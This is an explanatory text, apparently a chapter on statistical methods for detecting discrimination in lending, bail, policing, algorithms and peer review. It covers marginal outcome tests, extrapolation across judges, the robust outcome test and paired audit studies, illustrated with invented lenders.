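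The subtraction can give a wrong result even if the assignment is random. Officers must affect defaults only by approving or refusing, so the method fails if lenient officers also offer cheaper loans. The lenient officer must also approve everyone the strict officer would approve, a condition economists call *monotonicity*. If the officers disagree about which applicants are safe, the difference in defaults also reflects people whom only the strict officer would approve.

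### Marginal defendants and marginal borrowers

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018) to compare bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia. They adjusted for courtroom and time because judges are assigned almost at random only among cases heard in the same place and period. If judges are biased against Black defendants, marginal white defendants should commit more misconduct than marginal Black defendants, whether the bias comes from dislike or from false stereotypes. The researchers found this pattern and concluded that the judges were biased.

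Will Dobbie and other economists later applied the idea to a high-cost lender in Britain in a 2021 study. They used the near-random assignment of applications to loan examiners to compare the profits on marginal applicants. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when the researchers measured long-run profit, but the bias disappeared when they used the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. The examiners seem to have pursued the goal their employer rewarded, which happened to disadvantage some groups.

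### When marginal outcomes fail to reveal bias

The British result raises a problem that remains even if an auditor knows the marginal outcomes perfectly. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that comparing these outcomes between groups can fail as a test for bias if a decision-maker sets different risk limits for people in the same group. A bail judge might, for example, accept more risk from a defendant who has a job and children.

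Suppose a lender accepts a default risk of up to 8 percent from existing customers and up to 4 percent from new ones, whatever their group. Three-quarters of the marginal Green applicants are existing customers, but only a quarter of the marginal Blue applicants are. The marginal default rates are then 7 percent for Green and 5 percent for Blue. The test indicates bias against Blue applicants, even though the lender would treat Blue and Green applicants with the same file the same way.

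The test can even indicate bias against the wrong group. If the lender lowers both limits by one point for Green applicants only, and the mix of marginal applicants stays the same, the marginal default rates are 6 percent for Green applicants and 5 percent for Blue applicants. The test still indicates bias against Blue applicants, although the lender is now stricter with Green ones. This can happen even if existing customers are equally common in both groups overall, because the test depends only on applicants near the limits.

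Judges' mistakes about risk have the same effect as deliberately setting different risk limits for different defendants. Canay and colleagues cite evidence that bail judges overestimate the risk from defendants who face a serious charge but have little criminal history. These judges in effect set a lower limit for such defendants, and the error can distort the test even if it is unrelated to race.

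The test is valid if the limit depends only on the group and on factors the auditor can also see, because the difference between the marginal outcomes then equals the difference between the limits. But the model in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* allowed the limit to vary with other characteristics, so Canay and colleagues concluded that the paper's test did not match its definition of bias. They note that a later unpublished correction changed the definition.

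### Hull's reply

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the test by defining bias differently. Under his definition, a judge is unbiased if her decisions look as though she predicted misconduct accurately, using race and whatever else she noticed, and then applied the same risk limit to everyone.

If a judge's predictions are accurate and her limit is 40 percent for everyone, then 40 percent of the people exactly at the limit will commit misconduct, whatever their race. So if marginal misconduct rates differ by race, either her predictions are inaccurate or her limit varies by race. The auditor does not have to list what the judge knew, which would be hard when she also relied on a defendant's demeanour. Hull adds that a judge who overlooks some information but accurately interprets the rest should pass the test. Under the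 definition that Canay and colleagues use, the auditor might learn nothing about her from the test.

Hull's definition of bias covers dislike, false beliefs and the pursuit of some other goal, so the lender that preferred existing customers would count as biased. It leaves out accurate statistical discrimination, which is also illegal in lending. A lender could require larger reserves from Blue applicants because they lose their jobs more often, and it would not count as biased if the marginal default rates were equal across groups.

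The marginal rates also help show how accurately a judge predicts misconduct. If she ranks people by an accurate prediction, the additional people she releases as she becomes more lenient should be increasingly risky. Hull describes a study by Feigenberg and Miller of Texas state troopers, who passed the marginal test even though they searched minority drivers more often. Apart from this difference, the typical trooper seemed to choose which drivers to search almost at random.

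Lender C is similar, because it refuses a quarter of qualified Blue applicants at random. If its officers differ only in the reserves they require, marginal borrowers default 8 percent of the time in both groups, and the test misses the discrimination. But if the officers differ in how many qualified Blue applicants they turn away at random, marginal Blue borrowers default only 3.5 percent of the time, and the test can detect the discrimination.

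Hull disagrees with Canay and colleagues mainly about what to call bias. For an auditor testing for disparate treatment, the objection from Canay and colleagues matters more, because unequal marginal outcomes do not prove that the lender would have treated the same file differently. The objection also applies more strongly to lenders than to bail judges, because lenders have several business reasons to accept different default risks on different loans, while bail judges have a narrow legal goal.

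### Extending the curve to everyone

Marginal outcomes describe only the people about whom officers disagree. To learn about the others, an auditor can imagine an officer who approves everybody. Random assignment would give this officer a typical mix of applicants, so the default rate among the officer's borrowers would equal the average risk of the whole group. No real officer does this, but the auditor can plot the default rate among each officer's borrowers against the officer's approval rate, then extend the curve to 100 percent approval.

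The estimate depends on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate to full approval. Suppose lender A has one officer who approves only people with high reserves and another who also approves those with middling reserves. Among Green applicants, the first officer approves 60 percent, and 2 percent of those borrowers default. The second approves 80 percent, and 3.5 percent default. A straight line through these two points reaches 5 percent at full approval, but the true average risk is 6.8 percent. For Blue applicants, the line reaches 7.5 percent, and the true figure is 10.1 percent. Both estimates are too low because people with low reserves, whom neither officer approves, are much riskier than the line implies. This error is likely to be smaller when some officers approve nearly everyone.

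The average risk is enough to work out how often a lender approves people who would repay, without identifying those people individually:

approval rate among people who would repay = share of applicants who are approved and repay / (1 − average risk)

With the true average risks, the formula gives the same rates for lender A as counting people directly. The rate is 0.772 / 0.932, or 82.8 percent, for Green applicants and 0.579 / 0.899, or 64.4 percent, for Blue applicants. The auditor can calculate the rate for people who would default by dividing the share who are approved and default by the average risk.

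### Bail judges in New York

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. After adjustment for court and time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated the gap between white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning whether they would commit misconduct if released. They calculated one gap for defendants who would and another for those who would not, then averaged the two, weighting each by how common that group was. The table shows how the results depended on the way they extended the curves.

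| Method of extending the curve | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Release gap at equal misconduct potential | Share of the 6.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Flexible local fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

Arnold and colleagues use the last row as their main estimate because it gives the smallest gap. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of the difference in release rates remained after they adjusted for misconduct risk. To close even this gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year. About 87 percent of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

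To check the curves, the researchers replaced actual misconduct with a prediction based on each defendant's record, which they could also calculate for people in jail. Extending the curves gave averages close to the true ones. The researchers also calculated how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result. If the estimate for white defendants was right, the average risk for Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent for the gap to vanish, making the difference in risk almost twice the estimated 9 points.

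Calculating a range for the missing outcomes also avoids the need to choose a curve. A judge who releases 90 percent of defendants leaves only 10 percent of outcomes unknown, and each jailed defendant either would or would not have committed misconduct if released. Assuming the best and worst about that 10 percent put the overall gap between 4 and 7 points. At a release rate of 80 percent, the range widened to between 2 and 9 points.

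The estimates were also similar but too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero when the researchers allowed each judge's leniency to change over time. Another weakness is that misconduct includes new arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest a Black person who has committed a crime than a white person who has. This would exaggerate the risk for Black defendants and make the gap look too small. The gap was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which are less open to this problem and are the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

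The method does not require monotonicity, which is an advantage here because judges with similar release rates had noticeably different misconduct rates among the people they released. This suggests that some judges were better than others at judging risk.

### What each measure counts

The New York estimate and the marginal test measure different things, as the invented lenders show. In the table, lender C's officers are assumed to differ only in the reserves they require.

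| Lender | Default rate at the margin, Green / Blue | Approved among people who would repay, Green / Blue | Different rule for Blue applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% / 8% | 82.8% / 64.4% | No |
| B | 8% / 2% | 82.8% / 63.1% | Yes |
| C | 8% / 8% | 82.8% / 62.1% | Yes |
| D | 8% / 8% | 82.8% / 64.6% | No |

The marginal test identifies only lender B. Comparing people who would repay shows a large disparity at every lender, including A and D, which apply one standard to everybody.

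To close the gap, lender A would have to approve about 207 of the 400 Blue people with low reserves while still refusing every Green person with low reserves. Marginal default rates would then differ between the groups, and the lender would have a double standard in favour of Blue applicants. Hull notes that treating people with the same outcome equally on average generally requires treating people unequally at the margin.

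Arnold and colleagues present the New York result as a measure of disparate impact, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the gap came from biased judges. They looked for causes using a further model of how judges form predictions, and found both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

Their formula for omitted-variable bias also shows why the method would reveal less about mortgages. Adjusting for outcomes can never remove more of a gap than the difference in average risk between the groups. In New York, this difference was 9 points and the release gap was 6.8, so the adjustment could have removed the whole gap but did not. At lender A, the difference in risk is only 3.3 points, so at least 16.7 points of the 20-point gap must remain, whatever rule the lender uses. When few people default, the difference in risk is small, so a large gap will almost always remain after the adjustment.

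### An algorithm that did not use race

Researchers can also use judges' decisions to recover the missing outcomes when they test software. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a machine-learning model on the New York defendants whom judges had released. The model predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share that judges released.

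For each group, the researchers needed the average misconduct risk, which they took from the earlier study, and the share of defendants for whom the model recommended release and who would commit misconduct if released. The records show this share only for people whom a judge released, so the researchers calculated it for each judge and extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimates were 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants.

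The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among people with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76 percent of the total. The working paper, also titled *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), rounds the 7.9-point gap to 8 and puts the share at 77 percent. A simpler regression model, similar to a common risk-assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

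Most of the disparity was among people who would have committed misconduct. Dividing the two estimated shares by the average risks shows that the model recommended release for about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among people who would not have committed misconduct, the researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero. An auditor who checked only this second group might have missed the disparity.

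The selective labels problem had little effect on this measurement. Using only released defendants would have made the gap 1.2 points smaller. But New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, and the error could be larger where decision-makers approve fewer people.

Because race was not an input, the whole gap came from other inputs that differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

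### Correcting the inputs

In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, worked out how to remove this kind of gap from a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For such a model, the gap in scores between groups with the same misconduct potential is:

score gap = sum over all inputs of (difference in the input at equal misconduct potential × weight on the input)

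Suppose Black defendants have 0.5 more prior convictions on average than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because police watched them more closely. If the model adds 4 points of risk for each conviction, this input alone makes their scores 2 points higher on average than those of comparable white defendants.

1. For each input, estimate the average difference between the groups at equal misconduct potential.
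2. Subtract that difference from the input for every Black defendant. In the example, this means taking 0.5 off the number of convictions.
3. Fit a new model to the corrected inputs.

The first and third steps require misconduct outcomes for everyone, so the researchers again extended curves across judges. With 12 common inputs, an ordinary model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed this gap and had a 12.1 percent lower mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy.

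Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the greater accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which by itself reduced the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changed the disparity. Removing the disparity then made the model very slightly less accurate. Correcting the inputs using data on released defendants alone left only a small, statistically insignificant disparity, so a developer without randomly assigned judges might still achieve much of the benefit.

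The corrected model gives different scores to Black and white defendants with identical records, which may count as disparate treatment, but the ordinary model may be open to a claim of disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues say that current case law leaves the status of their models unclear. The correction also relies on defining fairness as equal scores for people with the same outcome, which can conflict with other definitions.

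### When an AI system supplies the variation

An AI system that applies one cut-off to everybody produces no lenient and strict decisions to compare, but its operator can create them by approving some people at random. Suppose lender A uses software to apply its reserves rule, and randomly approves one in ten of the people the software would refuse. It would make 20 extra loans to Green applicants and 40 to Blue applicants, and should expect 4 and 8 defaults respectively. Multiplying these defaults by ten, adding the defaults among borrowers the software approved, and dividing by the number of applicants in each group gives the true average risks of 6.8 and 10.1 percent, without extending a curve.

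The lottery would also test whether people with low reserves are as risky as the lender believes. If their true default rate were 8 percent instead of 20, about 3 of the 40 Blue borrowers would default, rather than 8. But 40 loans are too few for a precise estimate, since 8 defaults would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. A useful lottery would have to be larger or run longer, and the lender would bear the losses from defaults.

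Staggered thresholds cost less. The operator randomly assigns each application to a slightly higher or lower threshold and compares defaults, as with the strict and lenient officers. If the same score ranks everyone, monotonicity holds automatically, because anyone who passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. Comparing thresholds used in different months gives weaker evidence, because the economy or the mix of applicants may also have changed.

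If the software alone decides and the operator keeps the scores, an auditor can directly identify the marginal borrowers as those whose scores only just passed. Hull points out that comparing their outcomes then tests *calibration*, meaning that people with the same score default equally often in each group. The test needs no random variation, but it gives no information about people well below the cut-off.

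Past human decisions can help when the software provides no variation. A company that used to assign applications to loan officers at random can test a new model on those old cases before deploying it, as Arnold and colleagues did with New York's judges. They suggest that policy or price changes could also work if they alter who gets approved for reasons unrelated to risk. Comparing one lender with another is much less reliable, because applicants choose where to apply and may apply to several.

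Every version of this method needs a trustworthy measure of the outcome for the people who were approved. Whether a borrower defaults is fairly easy to record, but for a hiring tool, the only measure may be managers' ratings of the people it selected. If managers rate equally good Blue workers lower, random hiring would fill in the missing ratings, but the ratings would still be biased.

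## Running several tests on the same decisions

Few lenders assign applications to loan officers at random, so most auditors have to work with approval rates and default rates. Either rate can mislead on its own, and a hidden factor that lenders use can bias the benchmark test and Becker's outcome test in opposite directions. Gaebler and Goel (2025) combined the two tests in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. Their *robust outcome test* finds discrimination against a group only if lenders approve its members less often and the approved members also default less often. If only one is true, the result is inconclusive.

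### The theorem and its proof

The test uses only each group's approval rate and default rate, without controls. Let R be an applicant's risk of default given everything the lender knows, including factors hidden from the auditor. The lender approves everyone whose R is at or below a limit, t(Green) for Green applicants and t(Blue) for Blue applicants.

The theorem also needs a condition on who applies. As R rises, the Blue share of the applicants at that level of risk must move in one direction only. It may rise or fall, and it may stay level for a while, but it must not turn back. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. If it holds, and

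1. the lender approves some Blue applicants, but a smaller share of them than of Green applicants, and
2. approved Blue borrowers default less often than approved Green borrowers,

then t(Blue) is lower than t(Green), so the lender has a double standard.

The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that the lender is no stricter with Blue applicants than with Green ones. If the Blue share falls as risk rises, Blue applicants are the safer group. At any risk limit, the proportion of Blue applicants who qualify is at least as high as the proportion of Green applicants who do, and a more generous limit for Blue applicants can only raise it. The lender therefore cannot approve Blue applicants at a lower rate.

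If the Blue share rises with risk, Blue applicants are riskier than Green ones, both overall and among the people below any given limit. Under the same limit, Blue borrowers therefore can't default less often than Green ones, and a more generous limit for Blue applicants would only let in riskier people. In both cases, one of the two gaps is impossible unless the lender is stricter with Blue applicants. An auditor who observes both gaps can therefore conclude that the lender is stricter with them, without knowing which group is riskier.

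In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel extend the theorem to decision-makers who apply their limits imperfectly, as long as they are similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

A double standard in this sense can be unintentional. If a lender applies one limit to everybody but uses a model that overestimates the risk of Blue applicants, it in effect holds them to a stricter limit on their true risk. Accurate statistical discrimination is illegal in lending, but it is not a double standard under the theorem if the lender applies one limit to everybody.

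### The test on the invented lenders

All four lenders approve 80 percent of Green applicants and 60 percent of Blue applicants, so the verdict depends on the default rates.

| Lender | Default rate, Green / Blue | Verdict | Truth | Blue share of applicants at 2%, 8% and 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5% / 3.5% | Inconclusive | One rule | 43%, 43%, 67% |
| B | 3.5% / 2.0% | Double standard | Double standard | 50%, 50%, 50% |
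| C | 3.5% / 3.5% | Inconclusive | Random refusals | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| D | 3.5% / 2.5% | Double standard | One rule | 48%, 20%, 67% |

The test gives the right result for lender B but wrongly flags lender D, where the Blue share falls and then rises. Blue applicants there have an average default risk of 9.5 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for Green applicants. But few Blue applicants have middling reserves, so those below the limit are safer than the Green applicants below it. The theorem's condition rules out this combination.

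Gaebler and Goel give a similar counter-example, in which a lender applies the same limit to two groups. It approves 50 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second, and their repayment rates are 62 and 67 percent. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group, whose risks are more spread out. This can happen when lenders can tell good risks from bad much more easily in one group, for example because its members have longer credit records.

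The test does not flag lender C because the lender's random refusals leave the default rate unchanged. It would miss lender E, which refuses everyone from one district, for the same reason.

The robust test does no better than the ordinary outcome test on these lenders, because they all approve fewer Blue applicants. It helps when lenders approve the group with better outcomes more often. In one of Gaebler and Goel's illustrations, a lender applies the same limit to two groups, whose repayment rates are 71 and 64 percent. The outcome test wrongly finds a stricter standard for the group that repays more often, but the robust test does not, because that group also gets more loans.

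### How often the condition holds

Gaebler and Goel checked for the condition in records of 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform, 11,000 defendants in Florida, 1.1 million police stops in New York and 23,000 American law students. They estimated each person's chance of defaulting, reoffending, carrying a weapon or passing the bar exam. They divided people into ten bands by these estimates and calculated the racial make-up of each band. With some exceptions, each racial group's share rose or fell steadily across the bands.

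To see whether those exceptions mattered, the researchers simulated decisions about people with the same estimated risks, trying many combinations of limits for Black and White people. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. When the robust test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always correct, and when the limits were equal, the test was almost always inconclusive.

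The test misses many double standards when one group is much riskier than the other. It would be inconclusive in Browne and Tootell's second example, where minority borrowers default slightly more often even though they face the stricter limit. In the simulations, this happened most with the law school data, where the groups differed most.

These results are encouraging, but they rest on estimated risks. The lending model, for instance, was trained on data from people who had received loans, and the researchers did not have all the platform's data on them. The simulations therefore tested the exceptions visible in the recorded factors, and a hidden factor could create larger ones.

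### Checking the condition when risk is partly hidden

An auditor of lender D who sees only credit scores would estimate the same risk for every applicant. All applicants would then fall into a single band, half of it Blue, and the check would reveal no problem. With richer data, a clear reversal in the group shares is a reason to distrust a finding of discrimination, but a steady pattern is only weak evidence that the finding is sound.

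A random sample of complete files would be more useful. Among 100 applicants from each group at lender D, the auditor should find roughly 60 Green and 55 Blue people with high reserves, 20 Green and 5 Blue with middling reserves, and 20 Green and 40 Blue with low reserves. The shortage of Blue people in the middle would be easy to see. If software makes the decisions, the auditor can plot its scores for all applicants, including those refused, though nobody can check how accurate the scores are for people who never received a loan.

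Without such data, the auditor can still describe the kind of population that would produce the result under a single rule, and let readers judge how likely that population is. For example, a population like lender F's would explain lender B's figures.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. The signs are reversed here because a search is a burden. If officers search one group more often and those searches turn up contraband less often, the test indicates that they searched that group on weaker evidence.

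By this standard, 33 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given other research on policing. For most of those agencies, the robust test is inconclusive because they searched White people less often, so it does not show that they treated White people fairly.

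The researchers could not check the condition in California, where officers record many details only when they conduct a search. They relied instead on the condition holding approximately in the New York data. That comparison is imperfect because the New York records cover pedestrians and the California records mostly cover drivers. Among people stopped in New York, White people were the group more likely to be carrying something illegal, but in California they were probably the less likely group. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it does not measure how much weaker the evidence was.

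### Six measures of the mortgage market

For Black applicants in the US mortgage market as a whole, the robust test is inconclusive because lenders refuse them more often than White applicants, but Black borrowers also default more often. Asian applicants may be refused more often than White applicants even though Asian borrowers default less often. Bhutta and colleagues found that, before any controls, lenders refused Asian applicants 1.2 percentage points more often than White applicants. In the data that Elzayn and colleagues assembled, 1.8 percent of Asian borrowers defaulted, compared with 2.3 percent of White borrowers. Under the robust test, this pattern suggests a double standard, but the figures come from different samples and the test's condition may not hold.

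Elzayn and colleagues used six other measures instead of this test. They applied them to 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and to the repayment records of 39.3 million loans, using shorter periods for some measures. The right-hand column below gives one way each result for Black applicants could arise even if lenders applied the same rule to everyone.

| Measure | Black applicants compared with White applicants | Possible cause under one rule |
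|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Higher in every state | Lower reserves, as at lender A |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | Higher by 2 to 13 points, depending on the year | More borrowers near the limit |
| Default rate among marginal borrowers | Higher | Risks that lenders cannot see |
| Approvals among people with the same eventual outcome | Fewer among those who repaid; about equal among those who defaulted | More good borrowers near the limit |
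| Refusal rate at the same recorded factors | Higher, but the estimates differ more than sixfold | Factors that only lenders can see |
| Share of approvals, compared with share of the safest applicants | Slightly higher than the risk estimates imply | Strengths missing from the risk estimates |

For the last measure, which they call representativeness, the researchers ranked applicants by estimated default risk and selected the lowest-risk applicants, matching the number that lenders had approved. Black applicants made up a slightly smaller share of this group than of the applicants lenders approved.

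### People who applied twice

The third and fourth measures require knowing who was marginal and what would have happened to people whom a lender refused, which mortgage records normally don't show. Elzayn and colleagues obtained some of this information from people who applied to more than one lender. If one lender approves a person's application and another refuses a nearly identical one, that person is presumably close to the cutoff for approval. If the person takes the loan, the records also show whether someone whom one lender refused went on to repay.

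HMDA data do not identify applicants, so Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025) had to work out which applications came from the same person. *Precision Without Labels* describes their method, which they applied to 65.5 million applications from 2018 to 2023.

1. Sort the applications into groups that match exactly on nine characteristics, including the neighbourhood, the type of property and the applicant's race, sex and age.
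2. Within each group, pair applications that are close in date, income, loan amount, credit score and loan-to-value ratio.
3. Discard any pair in which both applications led to a loan, because a person can take out only one first mortgage on a property.

The rule about first mortgages also shows how accurate the pairing is. If p is the probability that an application leads to a loan, two different people will both take out loans with a probability of about p². Before the discarded pairs are removed, this gives a limit:

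share of false pairs ≤ share of pairs with two loans / p²

For example, if 80 percent of applications lead to loans, 64 percent of random pairs would contain two loans. If only 6.4 percent of the actual pairs do, at most 10 percent of the pairs are false. In the real data, the researchers found 314,344 pairs and estimated that in 92.3 percent of them, both applications came from the same person.

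Using these pairs, Elzayn and colleagues found that marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal White borrowers. If anything, this suggests that lenders held Black and Hispanic borrowers to a slightly more lenient standard, not a stricter one. The result for Black borrowers was the same in 28 of the 29 states included, though a state needed only five Black defaulters in the sample to qualify.

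Among people who took out a loan and repaid it, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than White applicants to have had every application approved. Among those who defaulted, the share was about 15 percent in both groups. The share for Black applicants who repaid was much closer to that of White applicants who defaulted than to that of White applicants who repaid.

### How both results can be true

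Suppose everyone applies to two lenders. The strict lender requires high reserves, while the lenient one also accepts middling reserves. Neither considers whether an applicant is Green or Blue. Blue borrowers with middling reserves lose their jobs more often, which neither lender knows, so 10 percent of them default instead of 8 percent.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves: high / middle / low | 600 / 200 / 200 | 400 / 250 / 350 |
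| Approved by both lenders | 600 | 400 |
| Approved only by the lenient lender | 200 | 250 |
| Default rate among those approved by one lender | 8% | 10% |
| Borrowers who repay | 772 | 617 |
| Share of these whom both lenders approved | 76% | 64% |

Comparing default rates among marginal borrowers makes the lenders look lenient towards Blue people, but comparing approval rates among people who would repay makes the lenders look harsh. The default rate at the margin depends on how risky the people near the limit turn out to be. The approval rate among people who would repay depends mostly on what share of them are near the limit, and that share is larger for Blue people.

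A double standard could produce the same pattern. If both lenders learned about the layoffs and demanded somewhat larger reserves from Blue applicants than from Green applicants with the same file, the default rate among marginal Blue borrowers might fall from 10 to 9 percent. That would still be higher than the rate among marginal Green borrowers.

Different hidden factors can therefore bias the two results. A factor that lenders use but the auditor can't see, such as reserves, does not bias the comparison of marginal borrowers if they really are at the limit, but a factor that is also hidden from the lenders, such as a later job loss, does. Any factor that puts more of one group near the limit affects the comparison of people who repay, whether or not the auditor can see it.

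### How marginal the marginal borrowers are

The paired applications come from different lenders, which may have different limits on default risk. If one lender accepts a risk of up to 4 percent and another up to 12 percent, anyone between the two limits gets one approval and one refusal. Suppose most Green people in this range have a risk near 5 percent and most Blue people have a risk near 11 percent. The "marginal" Blue borrowers will then default more often even though each lender applies one limit to everybody, so the problem of infra-marginality remains within this narrower range.

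The second lender may also have approved a better application than the one the first lender refused. Elzayn and colleagues found that people whose first application failed tended to report a higher income and ask for a smaller loan the next time, compared with people whose first application succeeded. Those whose first application failed may also have fixed problems that HMDA data do not record, such as missing documents.

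The sample is also small. About 22 percent of US borrowers apply for more than one mortgage, but the pairs contain only about 1 percent of the applications, and Elzayn and colleagues warn that the pairs may not be representative. The pairs also can't be used to study people who gave up after one refusal or were refused by every lender.

These problems weaken one of the mortgage study's conclusions. Elzayn and colleagues argue that the data are inconsistent with lenders deciding purely on default risk, because marginal default rates should then be equal across groups. But they assume that every lender has the same limit and that race does not predict default once you account for the lender's information. They acknowledge that the second assumption may be wrong. Their default models, which leave out race, underestimated the risk of Black applicants, and lenders' models may do the same.

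### Reporting tests that disagree

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), an audit of academic peer review, is a good model for reporting conflicting results. It examines ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. When reviewers' scores leave a paper on the borderline, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. With scores held equal, area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers.

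If the chairs had held these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than comparable papers from top institutions. The researchers could track both groups because most rejected papers are published elsewhere. They registered 27 comparisons in advance, covering institution, country and gender, and used measures such as citations and the venue where a rejected paper was eventually published. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the comparisons supported a higher standard.

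Ibrahim and colleagues report that they found no evidence of a higher standard, but they do not treat this as proof of equal treatment. They state that their data could have missed a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations in citations for institution and country. They also point out that the gap in acceptances was 3.4 points where an online preprint had made the authors identifiable before the decision, and 0.2 points elsewhere, which complicates any conclusion that the decisions were fair. Chairs may have used the authors' institutions to judge quality. If they did so accurately, later outcomes would not reveal it, but the conference's rules require reviewers to judge papers without knowing who wrote them.

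An evaluator of a lender can do much the same by choosing the tests before seeing the results and publishing both approval and default rates for every group. The report should keep "inconclusive" as a separate finding, since lenders A and C both receive it. Averaging the measures into one score would hide the disagreement between them, but some comparisons hold on every measure. In Elzayn and colleagues' state-by-state results, no state was among the ten best on all six measures, but Missouri did worse than ten other states on every one.

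Where the tests conflict, the report should name the hidden factors that could reconcile them and the data that would reveal those factors. For US mortgages, the default rates of marginal Black borrowers are evidence against a general policy of accepting less default risk from Black applicants, but not against random refusals or unequal help with paperwork. The 6-point gap shows that, among people who applied twice and repaid, lenders refused Black applicants more often, but not why. Records of job losses after closing would help test whether risks unknown to the lenders explain the higher default rate. A regulator could also compare Black and White applicants who applied to the same two lenders, to see whether the marginal borrowers in each group fell between the same limits.

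## Sending matched applicants to lenders and employers

Benchmark tests and outcome tests use decisions about real applicants, who may differ in ways the auditor cannot see. In an *audit study*, the researcher creates the applicants instead. Two people, or two written applications, present the same income, debts and credit history but appear to belong to different groups. If the two applicants are equal in everything else, the bias in the omitted-variable formula is zero and the observed gap is β.

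Suppose an auditor could send matched Green and Blue applicants with middling reserves to the four invented lenders. Lenders A and D would approve both. Lender B would approve only the Green applicant, and lender C would turn away the Blue applicant one time in four. The audit would therefore distinguish lender A from lender C, even though the two have identical approval and default rates. But the auditor has to choose the applicants' quality well. If both had high reserves, lender B would approve both, and the auditor would miss its double standard. An audit study also cannot detect disparate impact, because lender A refuses both applicants in any matched pair with low reserves.

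Researchers can send trained people, called testers, to an office in pairs, or they can send written applications or enquiries, which is called a *correspondence study*. (Some economists use "audit study" only for tests in person.)

### Why mortgage tests stop at an enquiry

In the United States, it is a federal crime to make a false statement to a bank to influence its decision on a loan. When the OCC planned to send testers to national banks in the early 1990s, it asked whether they would be breaking the law. The Justice Department's *OCC Mortgage Lending Testing Program* (1994) concluded that they would not, because they would only ask for information, would never fill in an application and did not intend to borrow. The opinion covered only that programme, and the Justice Department added that other people who made false statements in similar enquiries could be committing a crime. According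 to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FL Advocates Urge Congress to Declare Application Testing Legal* (2010), fair-lending groups were still asking for legislation 16 years later.

Mortgage audit studies therefore measure how loan officers respond to enquiries, not whether lenders approve loans. Those responses can affect who applies, how much they ask to borrow and how complete their files are, but they are separate from excess denials of completed applications.

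### Paired visits in Chicago and Los Angeles

In 2000, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent about 250 pairs of testers to mortgage lenders in Chicago and Los Angeles (Ross, Turner and colleagues, 2005, *Mortgage Lending in Chicago and Los Angeles*). Each pair had a White tester and a Black or Hispanic tester of the same sex and similar age. Both posed as first-time buyers who could afford a median-priced house with a 5 percent down payment and had one or two small blemishes on their credit records. The Black or Hispanic tester was always slightly better qualified.

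The testers visited separately and asked, up to three times if necessary, how expensive a house and how large a loan they could afford. Afterwards, each filled in a standard form without discussing the visit with their partner. The researchers chose lenders at random, giving those with more applications a higher chance of being chosen.

The table shows some of the results. Pairs that received equal treatment make up the rest of each row.

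| Treatment | City and group | White tester did better | Black or Hispanic tester did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loan quoted (differences above 5%) | Chicago, Hispanic | 51% | 20% |
| Number of loan products discussed | Chicago, Black | 39% | 17% |
| Advice on how to qualify | Chicago, Black | 51% | 29% |
| Follow-up contact | Chicago, Black | 13% | 1% |
| Size of loan quoted (differences above 5%) | Los Angeles, Black | 32% | 29% |
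| Advice on help with the down payment | Los Angeles, Black | 30% | 3% |

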